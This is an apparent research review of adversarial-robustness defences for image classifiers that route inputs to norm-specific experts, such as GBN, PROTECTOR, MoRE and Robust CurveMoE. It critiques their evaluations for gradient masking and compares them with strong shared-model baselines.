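On ImageNet-100, union accuracy is at most 38.18%, not the reported 39.65%. This cuts the lead over ERMC (37.52%) from 2.1 points to at most 0.7. The true figure is probably lower, because some images that survive the targeted attack will fail under AutoAttack or under another norm. The reported union accuracy was 2.3 points below the ordinary ℓ∞ accuracy. If the gap were the same here, union accuracy would be about 35.9%, roughly level with MSD.

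If the first reading is right, the results also show that AutoAttack can badly overestimate the robustness of a mixture with hard routing. At τ = 10 on ImageNet-100, the mixture kept 47.53% accuracy under ℓ∞ AutoAttack, three times its accuracy under an attack aimed at one expert.

On the second reading, the system may be more accurate than these figures indicate, because the router could still send some perturbed images to a better expert. The figures would then measure how much successful misrouting reduces accuracy, but not how often misrouting succeeds.

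#### Attacks that are still missing

With three norms and four experts, there are nine ways to send a perturbation to an expert selected for a different purpose, and Zhang and Wang tried one. The most obvious omission is an ℓ1 attack that steers images to the ℓ∞ expert. This was the most dangerous mismatch among Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 specialists, with 6.3% accuracy, compared with 22.1% for ℓ∞ attacks on the ℓ1 specialist. The tolerance rule should make the ℓ∞ expert in Robust CurveMoE less fragile than that, but only a test could show by how much. Zhang and Wang also didn't target the clean expert, which they selected without regard to any particular norm.

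If the attack pushes all three routers towards the ℓ1 expert, it tests only one of the 64 paths through the network. A version with experts in five layers had higher union accuracy (19.45% on CIFAR-100 and 42.93% on ImageNet-100), but it has 1,024 paths and no published result under a targeted attack.

Zhang and Wang also used a single weight, 0.8, for the routing term. Other weights might give a stronger attack, because the best balance between steering and fooling can vary by image. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) concluded from their attacks on published defences that no single strategy would have broken them all, and that testers can't automate adaptive attacks. The targeted figures are therefore better read as upper limits on robustness than as estimates.

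### Fooling the gates in gated batch normalization

In the 2020 version of their work, Liu and colleagues published two attacks that use knowledge of the gates. Both use PGD. The main results are on CIFAR-10, for a ResNet-20 with a gate at each of its 19 normalization layers.

The first attack takes ordinary adversarial examples of each type and perturbs them further to try to make all the gates misidentify the perturbation type. Attacking the gates made the perturbations less harmful. The network classified 71.4% to 73.2% of the resulting images correctly, depending on the type, whereas plain PGD had left accuracy at 58.5% for ℓ1, 69.5% for ℓ2 and 60.1% for ℓ∞.

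This is probably because the second stage has no term for the object label. Ordinary PGD has already pushed an image of a cat towards "truck", and the extra steps can undo this while pushing the gates towards a wrong perturbation type. An attacker who wants a wrong label would do better to keep the original examples, so the 71% to 73% is weak evidence of GBN's robustness.

The effect on the gates is more informative. The table gives their accuracy, in per cent, on images perturbed to fool them.

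| Gate | Clean | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Mean | Mean before the gate attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 69.7 | 48.2 | 54.7 | 70.2 | 60.7 | 84.6 |
| 7th | 65.1 | 49.2 | 51.0 | 72.4 | 59.4 | 74.8 |
| 13th | 61.9 | 40.3 | 45.1 | 66.8 | 53.5 | 68.2 |
| 19th | 54.2 | 40.0 | 40.3 | 60.0 | 48.6 | 65.9 |

ℓ1 and ℓ2 images are the easiest to disguise. At the first gate, accuracy falls by 37 points for ℓ1 and 34 for ℓ2, but by only 15 for ℓ∞ and 10 for clean images. More than half the ℓ1 images now get a wrong label there.

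Liu and colleagues emphasize that many gates still work. They suggest that gates in different layers rely on different features, so a perturbation within the norm limit can hardly fool all of them at once. This may well be true, but an attacker might need only a few wrong branches in the early layers, where Liu and colleagues' own ablation found that GBN helps most. They didn't report an attack on the first gate alone, or one that ignored gates whose choice didn't affect the label.

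The gates' remaining accuracy also looks too high for an attack with full knowledge of them. The gates had trained on ordinary PGD examples, never on perturbations designed to fool them. Carlini and Wagner evaded a similarly trained detector on every image, with slightly larger perturbations. A strong attack on a four-way classifier should be able to push its accuracy well below the 25% expected from guessing. The attack's 19 goals may have required conflicting perturbations, which would have made its task harder than a real attacker's.

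#### Choosing the branch by hand

In the second attack, the attacker picks one branch, uses it in every layer, and computes the perturbation as if the network had no gates. Accuracy on clean images is 80.7% whichever branch the attacker picks, so Liu and colleagues apparently classified the perturbed images with the ordinary gated network. The table shows that network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

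| Where PGD gets its gradient | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole gated network | 58.5 | 69.5 | 60.1 |
| Clean branch | 58.5 | 69.7 | 60.3 |
| ℓ1 branch | 56.4 | 69.4 | 61.1 |
| ℓ2 branch | 59.9 | 68.2 | 61.3 |
| ℓ∞ branch | 60.3 | 69.5 | 59.2 |

The matching branch gives the strongest attack for each norm, but accuracy is only 0.9 to 2.1 points lower than under plain PGD. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that GBN's robustness doesn't depend on obfuscated gradients. The test supports the narrower conclusion that the gates aren't blocking PGD's gradient, since an attack that bypasses them should otherwise have done much better. It can't reveal masking in the rest of the network, and it doesn't include attacks designed to control the routing.

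Perturbations computed on the clean branch are about as harmful as those computed on the other branches. This is surprising because perturbations computed on an undefended network usually do little harm to an adversarially trained one. The result suggests that the four branches behave very similarly, which would also explain why replacing soft routing with hard routing made almost no difference.

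If GBN's branches are interchangeable, misrouting is nearly harmless, but GBN's advantage is harder to explain. GBN would then resemble AVG, a shared model trained on clean, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ images together, yet AVG's union accuracy was 28.2%, compared with 48.7% for GBN.

On MNIST, the same test reveals little because PGD is too weak. The best hand-picked branch kept 95.4% accuracy under ℓ∞ PGD, but AutoAttack reduced the gated network's accuracy to 71.7%.

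### Signs of gradient masking in the GBN results

An attack with more steps should do at least as well as one with fewer steps within the same norm ball. Liu and colleagues' single-attack results for GBN don't follow this pattern. The next table gives accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 under four ℓ∞ attacks. The momentum attack takes ten steps and averages the current gradient with earlier ones. The momentum attack and PGD also had five random restarts, which the one-step method did not.

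| ℓ∞ attack (ResNet-20) | ℓ∞ specialist | MSD | GBN |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 54.3 | 46.4 | 56.0 |
| Momentum, 10 steps | 50.8 | 45.3 | 72.9 |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 44.7 | 42.6 | 58.1 |
| AutoAttack | 42.3 | 38.1 | 50.9 |

For the ℓ∞ specialist and MSD, accuracy falls with each row. For GBN, a single step does more damage than 1,000 steps, and ten steps with momentum do far less damage than either. The same order appears in GBN versions of VGG-16 (57.4% accuracy for one step, 58.8% for PGD and 73.8% for momentum) and WideResNet-28-10 (58.1%, 60.4% and 70.7%). On MNIST, one step left 89.5% accuracy and 50-step PGD left 96.3%. *Obfuscated Gradients* lists one-step attacks that beat iterative ones among the warning signs of gradient masking, because they suggest the iterative attack is getting stuck.

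The ℓ1 results show a similar reversal. Besides PGD, Liu and colleagues used the Brendel and Bethge attack, which starts from a misclassified image and follows the decision boundary towards the original. This attack was stronger than ℓ1 PGD against all ten networks other than GBN. The ℓ1 specialist's accuracy, for example, was 70.3% under PGD but 22.4% under the Brendel and Bethge attack. Against GBN the attack was weaker, leaving accuracy at 69.1%, compared with 58.5% under PGD. GBN's reported ℓ1 accuracy of 57.7% therefore depends almost entirely on PGD, which overestimated the ℓ1 specialist's accuracy by 48 points.

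On Tiny-ImageNet, GBN was more accurate under ten of the twelve attacks than on clean images. Only Gaussian noise and AutoAttack lowered its accuracy. It classified 43.4% of clean images correctly, compared with 55.7% after ℓ1 PGD and 53.9% after ℓ2 PGD. One possible cause is label leaking. An attacker normally uses the true label to compute a perturbation, so the perturbation can carry information about that label, and a network trained on such images may learn to use that information. Its high accuracy under attack would then depend on information that a different attack could remove.

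#### Inconsistent AutoAttack figures

AutoAttack's combined accuracy can be no higher than the lowest accuracy under any of its four component attacks. Liu and colleagues reported the combined and component figures for CIFAR-10:

| ℓ∞ attack (accuracy in per cent) | MSD | Two branches with a gate | GBN |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy loss | 44.3 | 53.5 | 60.8 |
| APGD, second loss | 39.1 | 62.4 | 58.9 |
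| FAB | 39.3 | 40.9 | 70.2 |
| Square Attack | 46.1 | 14.5 | 60.3 |
| Reported combination | 38.1 | 40.8 | 50.9 |

The two-branch network with a gate has a reported accuracy 26 points higher against the combination of attacks than against Square Attack, which is impossible if both figures refer to the same network and images. If the Square Attack figure is right, the network's ℓ∞ accuracy and union accuracy are both at most 14.5%, instead of the reported 40.1% and 20.7%.

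The same violation occurs for 11 of the 26 combinations of defence and dataset in the AutoAttack results. Most of the other gaps are small, though one reaches 7 points. GBN is affected only on Tiny-ImageNet, by 0.4 points. Random variation between runs could explain gaps that small, but not one of 26 points.

Square Attack, which uses no gradients, succeeded against the two-branch network on many images where the three gradient-based attacks failed. This is strong evidence of gradient masking in the design most closely related to GBN.

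The GBN paper's own results are more mixed. Square Attack was no stronger than APGD, and two attacks that estimate gradients from the network's outputs were weaker still, leaving accuracy at 64.2% and 69.8%. Adding PGD steps lowered accuracy steadily, from 60.0% at 50 steps to 58.1% at 1,000. Severe gradient masking would probably have produced a result like the two-branch network's.

But GBN's accuracy under the combined attacks is 8.0 points below its lowest accuracy under any single attack, compared with 1.0 point for MSD. So even the strongest single attack on GBN failed on at least 8% of the test images where another attack succeeded. When attacks succeed on such different images, a further attack is likely to break more.

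GBN's ℓ∞ robust accuracy is 49.9% and MSD's is 38.0%, so GBN would lose its lead if a better attack broke about 24% of the images it now appears to classify robustly. The targeted attack on Robust CurveMoE caused a 26% drop on CIFAR-100 at its strictest tolerance, and the same proportional drop would take GBN to 36.9%, just below MSD. On ImageNet-100, the drop was only 9%, which would leave GBN well ahead. The two designs differ too much for these results to predict GBN's accuracy, but they show that a joint attack of known strength could decide the comparison.

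### The evidence for PROTECTOR and MoRE

Maini and colleagues proved that an attacker faces a trade-off, but only experiments can show how well PROTECTOR resists attacks on photographs. In experiments, its lead in union accuracy was over 5%.

A joint attack can remove an advantage of that size. On CIFAR-100, the targeted attack lowered Robust CurveMoE's ordinary ℓ∞ accuracy by 5.1 points at the strictest tolerance and 12.6 points at the loosest. PROTECTOR is closer to the loosest setting, because each specialist trains against its own perturbation type with no minimum accuracy required under the others, but its router learns from perturbation-type labels and may be harder to steer.

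With three specialists and three norms, testing this takes only nine joint attacks per image, one for each combination. Accuracy under the six mismatched combinations would show directly whether the trade-off protects images that reach the wrong specialist.

MoRE's soft gate adds the experts' outputs together, so PGD's gradient can pass through it without the sudden jumps of hard routing. Xu and colleagues also ran RayS, which needs no gradients, and MoRE kept more accuracy under RayS than under PGD for both norms. This shows no sign of gradient masking, but it is weak evidence against it, because RayS was also weaker than PGD against most of the single networks in the comparison. AutoAttack would have been a better check, but they didn't report results for it.

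Neither test aims at MoRE's obvious weak point, the expert trained only on clean images. With soft routing, the attacker doesn't need to make the gate prefer this expert. Suppose the experts output probabilities. Under attack, the robust experts give the right class 60% and a wrong class 20%, while the clean expert gives the wrong class 99% and the right class 1%. The mixture answers wrongly as soon as the clean expert's weight exceeds 29%:

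0.99w + 0.20(1 − w) > 0.01w + 0.60(1 − w), so w > 0.29

An attack whose loss includes a term for the clean expert's weight would show whether the gate can keep that weight below such a level. The mixture's modest clean accuracy suggests that the gate has learned to limit the clean expert's weight, but the weights it assigns on ordinary PGD examples don't show how far an attacker can move them.

Xu and colleagues contrast MoRE with earlier ensembles designed to resist several attack algorithms. The members of one such ensemble are trained to make different mistakes, in the hope that a perturbation that fools one won't fool the rest. Tramèr and colleagues later broke this defence and twelve others. Their result doesn't carry over to MoRE, because MoRE has a gate and adversarially trained experts, but it is a reason not to assume that varied members will stop an attacker who targets them all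 together.

### Tests by other researchers

The designers themselves produced nearly all of this evidence, so outside tests would add a great deal.

MoRE has had a limited one from Hou and Liu, who roughly reproduced its accuracy under ℓ∞ PGD but didn't target the gate.

No independent re-evaluation of PROTECTOR appears to have been published. Zhang and Wang compared Robust CurveMoE with MSD and ERMC, which both use one set of parameters for every image, rather than with another routed defence. Their joint attack would need little change to work on PROTECTOR, which has only one router. For GBN, it would need a separate routing term for each gate, or for the few gates that affect the label most.

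## Shared and separate features, and the comparison with one shared model

A router is worth defending only if the specialists behind it can do something that one shared model can't. That depends partly on how much robustness to different norms relies on the same features inside a network. Here, a feature is shared if relying on it makes a network more accurate under several perturbation types.

In a photograph of a truck, the vehicle's high-contrast outline probably survives both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks. An ℓ∞ attacker can't erase it by shifting every value by eight brightness steps, and an ℓ1 attacker who can fully change twelve values can break it in only a few places. A bright four-pixel headlight survives the ℓ∞ attack, but the ℓ1 attacker can black out all twelve of its values. A faint texture across the whole vehicle, five brightness steps deep, survives the ℓ1 attack but not the ℓ∞ attack.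 Tramèr and Boneh's data model contains features like the headlight and the texture but none like the outline, so robustness to both norms is impossible there.

Researchers usually infer such features from how networks respond to training, and seldom identify them directly. If two specialists rely on much the same features, a little training should turn one into the other. If they rely on different features, training that improves robustness under one norm should reduce it under the other.

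### Turning one specialist into another

Croce and Hein took networks trained against a single norm and trained them for three more epochs against the union. Their method, E-AT (extreme norm adversarial training), attacks each batch in either ℓ1 or ℓ∞ and never in ℓ2. It favours the norm under which the network has recently made more errors. The probability of choosing ℓ1 is

e₁/(e₁ + e∞)

where e₁ and e∞ are the recent error rates. With errors of 92% and 52%, roughly those of an ℓ∞ specialist, ℓ1 gets 64% of the batches. The table gives the results for a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

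| Starting network | Union accuracy before | Union accuracy after 3 epochs | Clean accuracy after 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean images | 0.0 | 29.8 | 66.6 |
| ℓ1 specialist | 22.0 | 40.1 | 83.5 |
| ℓ2 specialist | 23.1 | 39.1 | 85.4 |
| ℓ∞ specialist | 7.7 | 41.2 | 82.3 |

A network trained from scratch with E-AT needs 80 epochs to reach 42.4%. Every specialist gets close to that after three epochs of E-AT, while a network first trained on clean images is still far behind. The specialists had therefore learned something useful against norms they had never trained on. After fifteen epochs, the clean network reaches 40.0% and the ℓ∞ specialist 43.2%, so more training closes much of the gap.

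The norm used to train the starting network matters little. Croce and Hein also started from a ResNet-50 trained against perturbations limited by a learned measure of how different two images look to people. It reached 42.3%, compared with 41.7% when starting from an ℓ2 specialist and 43.4% from an ℓ∞ specialist with the same architecture. Adversarial training in general seems to produce features that help against all these norms.

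A specialist's accuracy under another norm poorly predicts how quickly it can learn to resist that norm. In a very large network, WideResNet-70-16, the ℓ∞ specialist had 8.1% accuracy under ℓ1 attacks and the ℓ2 specialist had 34.6%. After three epochs of ℓ1 training, the ℓ∞ specialist reached 70.2% and the ℓ2 specialist 68.9%. Three epochs is little time to learn many new features, so the ℓ∞ specialist probably had most of them already and changed how much it relied on each. However, the same training lowered its accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks from 65.6% to 33.9%.

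This reduces the training needed for a routed defence, because a defender can train one network fully and derive the other specialists from it in a few epochs each.

#### How far ℓ2 robustness comes free

At the usual radii, ℓ2 robustness needs hardly any separate training. Croce and Hein recorded which norm gave the highest loss during MAX training and which kind of step MSD chose. Both methods used ℓ∞ most often, ℓ1 three to four times less often, and ℓ2 almost never.

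Whether a separate ℓ2 expert adds anything may depend on the radius the defender chooses. The geometric argument for linear classifiers implies ℓ2 robustness only up to a radius of about 0.62. In *RAMP*, Jiang and Singh (2024) trained networks for an ℓ2 radius of 1.5 without changing the other two radii. E-AT then had 25.5% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks, compared with 35.7% for MAX, which trains on ℓ2 perturbations. At a radius of 0.5, the two methods are about equal.

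#### Attacks outside the training set

Training against several norms can also make a network more robust to unseen attacks than any specialist. Croce and Hein tested WideResNet-28-10 networks on eight attacks absent from training, including adversarial patches, frames, fog and changes to JPEG compression coefficients. Under the JPEG attack, the E-AT network was 38.7% accurate and the best specialist 25.5%. Across all eight attacks, union accuracy was 15.9% for E-AT and 8.6% for the best specialist, which was trained against ℓ1 attacks.

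A system that sent each JPEG-attacked image to one of the three specialists would classify at most 25.5% of them correctly, unless different specialists succeeded on different images. Routing by norm loses some of the generalization that comes from learning all the norms together.

### Averages of specialists and paths between them

If specialists use their features in similar ways, averaging their parameters should give a working network. Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023), in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, tried this with WideResNet-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10. A model soup is a weighted sum of the parameters of several networks:

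θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + w₃θ₃, with w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1

The averaged model is a single network, so it takes no more compute to run than any one of the networks used to make it. Averaging works only if corresponding parameters have similar functions, which is unlikely in networks that start from different random parameters. Croce and colleagues therefore trained one specialist fully and fine-tuned copies of it against each of the other norms for ten epochs.

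Robustness changed smoothly as weight moved from one specialist to another. When ℓ2 was paired with either ℓ1 or ℓ∞, some mixtures were more robust under a norm than the specialist trained for it. For example, a mixture of 90% ℓ∞ specialist and 10% ℓ2 specialist had higher ℓ∞ accuracy than the ℓ∞ specialist alone. But whether two norms reinforce each other can depend on the dataset. On ImageNet, ℓ∞ accuracy was highest when the ℓ∞ specialist had a weight above 1, which means subtracting some of the change that ℓ2 training had made.

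Mixtures of the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ specialists traded one kind of robustness for the other, and joint training balanced the two better. The best soup for the union contained only these two specialists and reached 42.0%, compared with 47.2% for joint training with MAX. So an average of specialists lacks at least some of what a shared model learns about resisting both norms.

The soup's ingredients all descend from one network, so these results are weak evidence about specialists trained independently. Wang, Li and Liu (2023), in *Robust Mode Connectivity-Oriented Adversarial Defense*, started from two separately trained networks, an ℓ∞ specialist and an ℓ2 specialist with a radius of 1, and connected them by a curve in parameter space, as in Robust CurveMoE. When they trained the curve on clean images, the networks along it had low accuracy under both attacks. When they trained it with MSD, using both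 norms, many of the networks were robust to both attacks.

Neither result settles how much the two specialists share. Clean training would probably destroy robustness even if the specialists relied on identical features. Adversarial training of the curve is itself training against several norms, and the newly trained bend contributes half of the weight at the midpoint, so the network there may reflect the new training more than the specialists.

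*Deep Adversarial Defense Against Multilevel-Lp Attacks* (2024) applies the same idea to ℓ1 and ℓ∞ endpoints and trains the curve on the worse of the two perturbations. Its main assumption is that a robust path exists between these norms. The curve in Robust CurveMoE only partly supports this assumption, because robustness to each norm declines towards the other norm's endpoint.

### Specialists as teachers of one network

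Specialists can also help during training and then disappear. Liu, Lau and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual Adversarial Training*, trained four ResNet-18 networks together on CIFAR-10, one specialist for each norm and a generalist for all three. Only the generalist is needed at test time. For a perturbation of type m, its loss is

(1 − α) × (classification loss on the attacked image) + α × KL(pₘ(x) ‖ p₀(x + δₘ))

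where p₀ and pₘ are the class probabilities from the generalist and the specialist. The KL divergence measures how far the generalist's answer on the attacked image is from the specialist's answer on the clean one. The specialist's probabilities carry more information than a bare label, for example that a picture of a truck also looks somewhat like a car.

Liu, Lau and colleagues combined this loss with three established ways of choosing training perturbations. The next table gives union accuracy in per cent.

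| Training perturbations | One network alone | Generalist with specialist teachers |
|---|---|---|
| AVG | 40.6 | 45.9 |
| MAX | 34.9 | 48.0 |
| MSD | 47.0 | 47.7 |

The gain of 13.1 points for MAX is measured against a weak network. Maini and colleagues had released the networks in the middle column, and Croce and Hein later trained a better MAX network that reached 44.0% under stronger attacks. Liu, Lau and colleagues also tested the generalists without AutoAttack, using much the same attacks that had overestimated MSD's robustness, so the generalists' true union accuracies are probably lower too.

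The gain also need not come from combining norms. When Liu, Lau and colleagues trained two networks together, both against ℓ∞, accuracy under PGD rose from 49.5% to 57.2% for one and 56.3% for the other. Learning from another network's probabilities evidently helps even when that network was not trained against other norms. A useful control would be to train the generalist with three teachers that were all trained against the same norm.

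### Signs of conflict between perturbation types

The clearest failures of transfer involve perturbations that norm balls describe badly. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them with 32 attacks of five types at various sizes: ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞, a JPEG attack, and elastic deformation, which moves pixels along a smoothly varying field.

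Kang and colleagues found that training against large elastic deformations generally raised accuracy under large elastic attacks but lowered it under every other type. They varied the size of every attack, so the result doesn't depend on one choice of radius. The cause could be that the useful features conflict, or that a ResNet-50 lacks the capacity to learn all of them well. Repeating the experiment with larger networks would help distinguish these explanations.

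The results were milder among the norms. Compared with ℓ∞ training, ℓ2 training gave slightly lower accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks and higher accuracy under all the others. This fits the results from the model soups, where ℓ2 specialists mixed well with specialists for both neighbouring norms.

The frequency test by Liu and colleagues is better evidence that specialists use separate features than that a router can recognize perturbation types. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ specialists were vulnerable to different frequencies of the same noise, which suggests that they rely on different content in the same image. But the attacks used to train them also differed in how strongly they perturbed the images, so the norm may not be the only cause.

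#### The conflict between ℓ1 and ℓ∞

According to Jiang and Singh, the main conflict is between ℓ1 and ℓ∞ robustness. When they trained an ℓ∞ specialist on ℓ1 perturbations for one epoch, it lost much of its ℓ∞ robustness, and E-AT also greatly reduced it. They attribute this to attacks in different norms producing different distributions, an explanation similar to the multi-domain hypothesis behind GBN. To address the conflict, they keep a single network and change the training loss.

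For each image, the method creates an ℓ∞ and an ℓ1 perturbation. If the network classifies the ℓ∞ version correctly, the loss penalizes the difference between its outputs on the two versions, which keeps the ℓ1 output close to one that was already correct. A second term, as in MAX, is the loss on the more damaging of the two perturbations. The full method adds updates from training on clean images, but only in layers where they point in roughly the same direction as the adversarial updates.

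On training images, one epoch of fine-tuning with the two loss terms preserved 14% more union robustness than E-AT and 28% more than plain ℓ1 training. Because changing the loss reduced the conflict this much, the conflict isn't entirely between features. The advantage was smaller in longer training. A PreAct ResNet-18 trained from scratch reached 44.6% union accuracy with RAMP and 44.0% with MAX, a difference no larger than the variation between runs.

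Jiang and Singh propose identifying the conflicting pair as the two norm balls with the largest volumes. For CIFAR-10, this rule would pair ℓ∞ with ℓ2, but they chose ℓ∞ and ℓ1. In 3,072 dimensions, the ℓ∞ ball has the same volume as a cube with sides of 0.063, compared with 0.037 for the ℓ2 ball and 0.021 for the ℓ1 ball. The specialists' accuracies are better evidence that ℓ1 and ℓ∞ conflict.

### Which layers benefit from separate parameters

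A network could share most of its features and still need separate parameters in a few places. Zhang and Wang looked for such places when they chose the expert layers of Robust CurveMoE. For each layer and each norm, they computed

(average squared length of the loss gradient for the layer's parameters) / (number of parameters in the layer)

In a small vision transformer, a few blocks had much larger scores than the rest. Some scored highly for clean images and for every norm, while others mattered much more for certain objectives. The network seems to contain both general and more specialized layers.

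The score measures how strongly the loss depends on a layer, but not whether different norms require different changes to that layer. Suppose the gradients for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are both (3, 4) in one layer, and (2, 0) and (−2, 0) in another. The first layer scores 12.5 and the second scores 2. Yet the first layer does not need separate experts, because a single update lowers both losses, while in the second any change that lowers one loss raises the other. The angle between the gradients would measure conflict more directly.

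Zhang and Wang then varied the number of layers with separate experts. The table shows percentage accuracy under AutoAttack. All columns but the last are for CIFAR-100.

| Expert layers | Clean images | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Union | Union, ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58.34 | 28.40 | 36.48 | 19.71 | 18.23 | 39.65 |
| 5 | 62.10 | 31.98 | 40.31 | 21.81 | 19.45 | 42.93 |
| 7 | 62.85 | 31.35 | 40.40 | 21.23 | 19.18 | 42.35 |

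Increasing the number of expert layers from three to five raises every figure, and increasing it to seven changes little. The small drop in union accuracy at seven layers is within the variation between runs. These results are consistent with a conflict confined to a few layers. They could also arise because all the shared layers stay frozen during the last stage of training, so adding expert layers lets more of the network adapt, which might help even if every image used the same expert. A version with one trainable copy of each selected layer would separate these effects, and a version with experts in the lowest-scoring layers would test whether the choice of layers matters.

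In the ablation by Liu and colleagues, separate normalization helped most in early layers. One of their explanations is that early layers are more critical to robustness in general. If so, the result reflects the importance of those layers more than any conflict between norms. The scores used for Robust CurveMoE are ambiguous in the same way.

Robustness in GBN kept rising as more layers received branches, while in Robust CurveMoE it levelled off at five. A new branch in GBN adds only a few numbers per channel, and the convolutions still learn from every image. In Robust CurveMoE, top-1 routing means that each copy of an expert layer learns only from the images routed to it, so adding copies may leave each one with too little training data.

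### Comparing like with like

Specialists outperform a shared model by very different margins depending on who trains the shared model. The next table lists the published union accuracies of MSD on CIFAR-10.

| Source | Network | Union accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues | PreAct ResNet-18 | 47.0 |
| Croce and Hein, same network, stronger attack | PreAct ResNet-18 | 41.4 |
| Croce and Hein, new training | PreAct ResNet-18 | 43.9 |
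| Croce and Hein, new training | WideResNet-28-10 | 46.9 |
| Liu and colleagues | ResNet-20 | 37.9 |
| Liu and colleagues | VGG-16 | 38.9 |
| Liu and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | 40.0 |

The two rows for WideResNet-28-10 matter most. With the same method and architecture, Croce and Hein scored 6.9 points higher than Liu and colleagues, despite using a slightly larger ℓ∞ radius and a stronger ℓ1 attack. The baseline in the GBN paper was evidently far below what a shared model could achieve.

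On this network, GBN's reported union accuracy is 51.5%, 11.5 points above the weak baseline but only 4.1 points above the best shared model that Croce and Hein trained, a MAX network with 47.4%. The comparison with the MAX network still favours GBN, because GBN's ℓ1 figures depend mostly on PGD.

#### How much a matching specialist could add

For the other routed designs, union accuracy can't exceed the weakest specialist's accuracy on its own norm, even with perfect routing. The table compares, in per cent, this limit with the union accuracy of the best published shared model of the same architecture, using results from Croce and Hein and from Jiang and Singh.

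| Dataset and network | Weakest matching specialist | Best shared model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreAct ResNet-18 | 48.1 (ℓ∞) | 44.6 (RAMP) | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 52.0 (ℓ∞) | 47.4 (MAX) | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16, extra data | 65.6 (ℓ∞) | 53.3 (RAMP) | 12.3 |
| ImageNet, XCiT-S (a vision transformer) | 33.9 (ℓ1) | 29.1 (RAMP) | 4.8 |

In the first row, perfect routing could gain at most 3.5 points, and it would need three networks. Three ResNet-18 specialists have about 33 million parameters, not counting the router, and one WideResNet-28-10 has about 36 million. Trained with MAX, the WideResNet reaches 47.4%, while the three specialists could reach 48.1% with a perfect router, so the specialists have almost no advantage at roughly equal total size. However, the WideResNet needs more computation per image. An epoch of ℓ∞ training took 922 seconds for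 the WideResNet and 151 seconds for a ResNet-18.

The third row favours routing more. The shared model's ℓ∞ accuracy is about 11 points lower than the ℓ∞ specialist's, and a perfect router could in principle recover that loss. Training the shared model for longer might narrow the gap, since it was only briefly fine-tuned against the union, while the specialist had full adversarial training.

Misrouting is also very harmful at this scale, because the ℓ∞ specialist has so little ℓ1 robustness. None of the published CIFAR-10 results for GBN, PROTECTOR or MoRE use such a large network, so nobody has yet shown whether a router could gain the extra 12 points.

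### Parameters and running costs

Counting only the experts can give a misleading idea of a routed network's size. The 19 normalization layers of a ResNet-20 have 688 channels in total, so GBN's three extra sets of means and variances add only 4,128 numbers to a network of about 270,000 parameters.

The gates are much larger, and the 18 later ones each have a hidden layer of 512 units. Even if each of these gates received only one average per channel, together they would have about 390,000 parameters, more than the ResNet-20. A 44-layer network from the same family has about 660,000 parameters, so it would have made a fairer shared baseline. GBN takes more than three times as long to run as an ordinary ResNet-20, so the 44-layer network would probably still be faster than GBN if its running time grew in proportion to its depth.

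MoRE stores five ResNet-18 experts and a gate of the same size, about 67 million parameters in all. Its soft routing runs all six networks on every image. PROTECTOR stores three specialists and a perturbation classifier but runs only the classifier and one specialist on each image. If all four networks are the same size, PROTECTOR needs four times the memory and about twice the computation of a single network.

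Robust CurveMoE needs less computation because its routers choose one expert per layer, which keeps the work per image close to that of an ordinary network. Zhang and Wang don't publish parameter counts, but the standard dimensions of their vision transformer suggest that each expert layer, a two-layer block, has about 296,000 parameters. Four experts require three extra copies of this block.

| Expert layers | Extra parameters (millions) | Increase over the single network |
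|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 | 48% |
| 5 | 4.4 | 80% |
| 7 | 6.2 | 112% |

The single-network baselines have about 5.5 million parameters. Five expert layers beat the best baseline on ImageNet-100 by 5.4 points in union accuracy, but with 80% more parameters. A wider transformer of the same total size, trained for as long, would show how much of that gain depends on routing. Adding expert layers also lengthens training, which took 14.6 hours with three layers and 35.5 hours with seven on CIFAR-100.

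### Recent results for shared models

In 2024, Jiang and Singh fine-tuned a WideResNet-70-16 with their method, RAMP, and reached 53.3% union accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 51.6% for E-AT on the same network. A WideResNet-28-10 fine-tuned in the same way reached 52.9% with about a seventh of the parameters, so size alone seems to improve shared models trained like this only slightly. On ImageNet, RAMP's lead over E-AT was larger, at 29.1% to 23.4% on the XCiT-S transformer.

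The 2026 comparison by Zhang and Wang uses harder or different datasets, so its figures can't extend that record. The best shared model in that comparison was ERMC, a single network selected with the curve method of Wang and colleagues. Its union accuracy, 15.86% on CIFAR-100 and 37.52% on ImageNet-100, was slightly higher than MSD's, but its accuracy under ℓ1 attacks was much lower than MSD's.

Zhang and Wang didn't include MAX, E-AT or RAMP in their comparison. They used a WideResNet-28-10 for CIFAR-100. With that architecture, Croce and Hein had found MAX half a point better than MSD on CIFAR-10, and Jiang and Singh found RAMP 2.4 to 4.8 points better than E-AT when they fine-tuned networks of that kind. Robust CurveMoE's default version leads ERMC by just over two points on each dataset. A stronger shared baseline could plausibly close that gap, even without an attack on the router.
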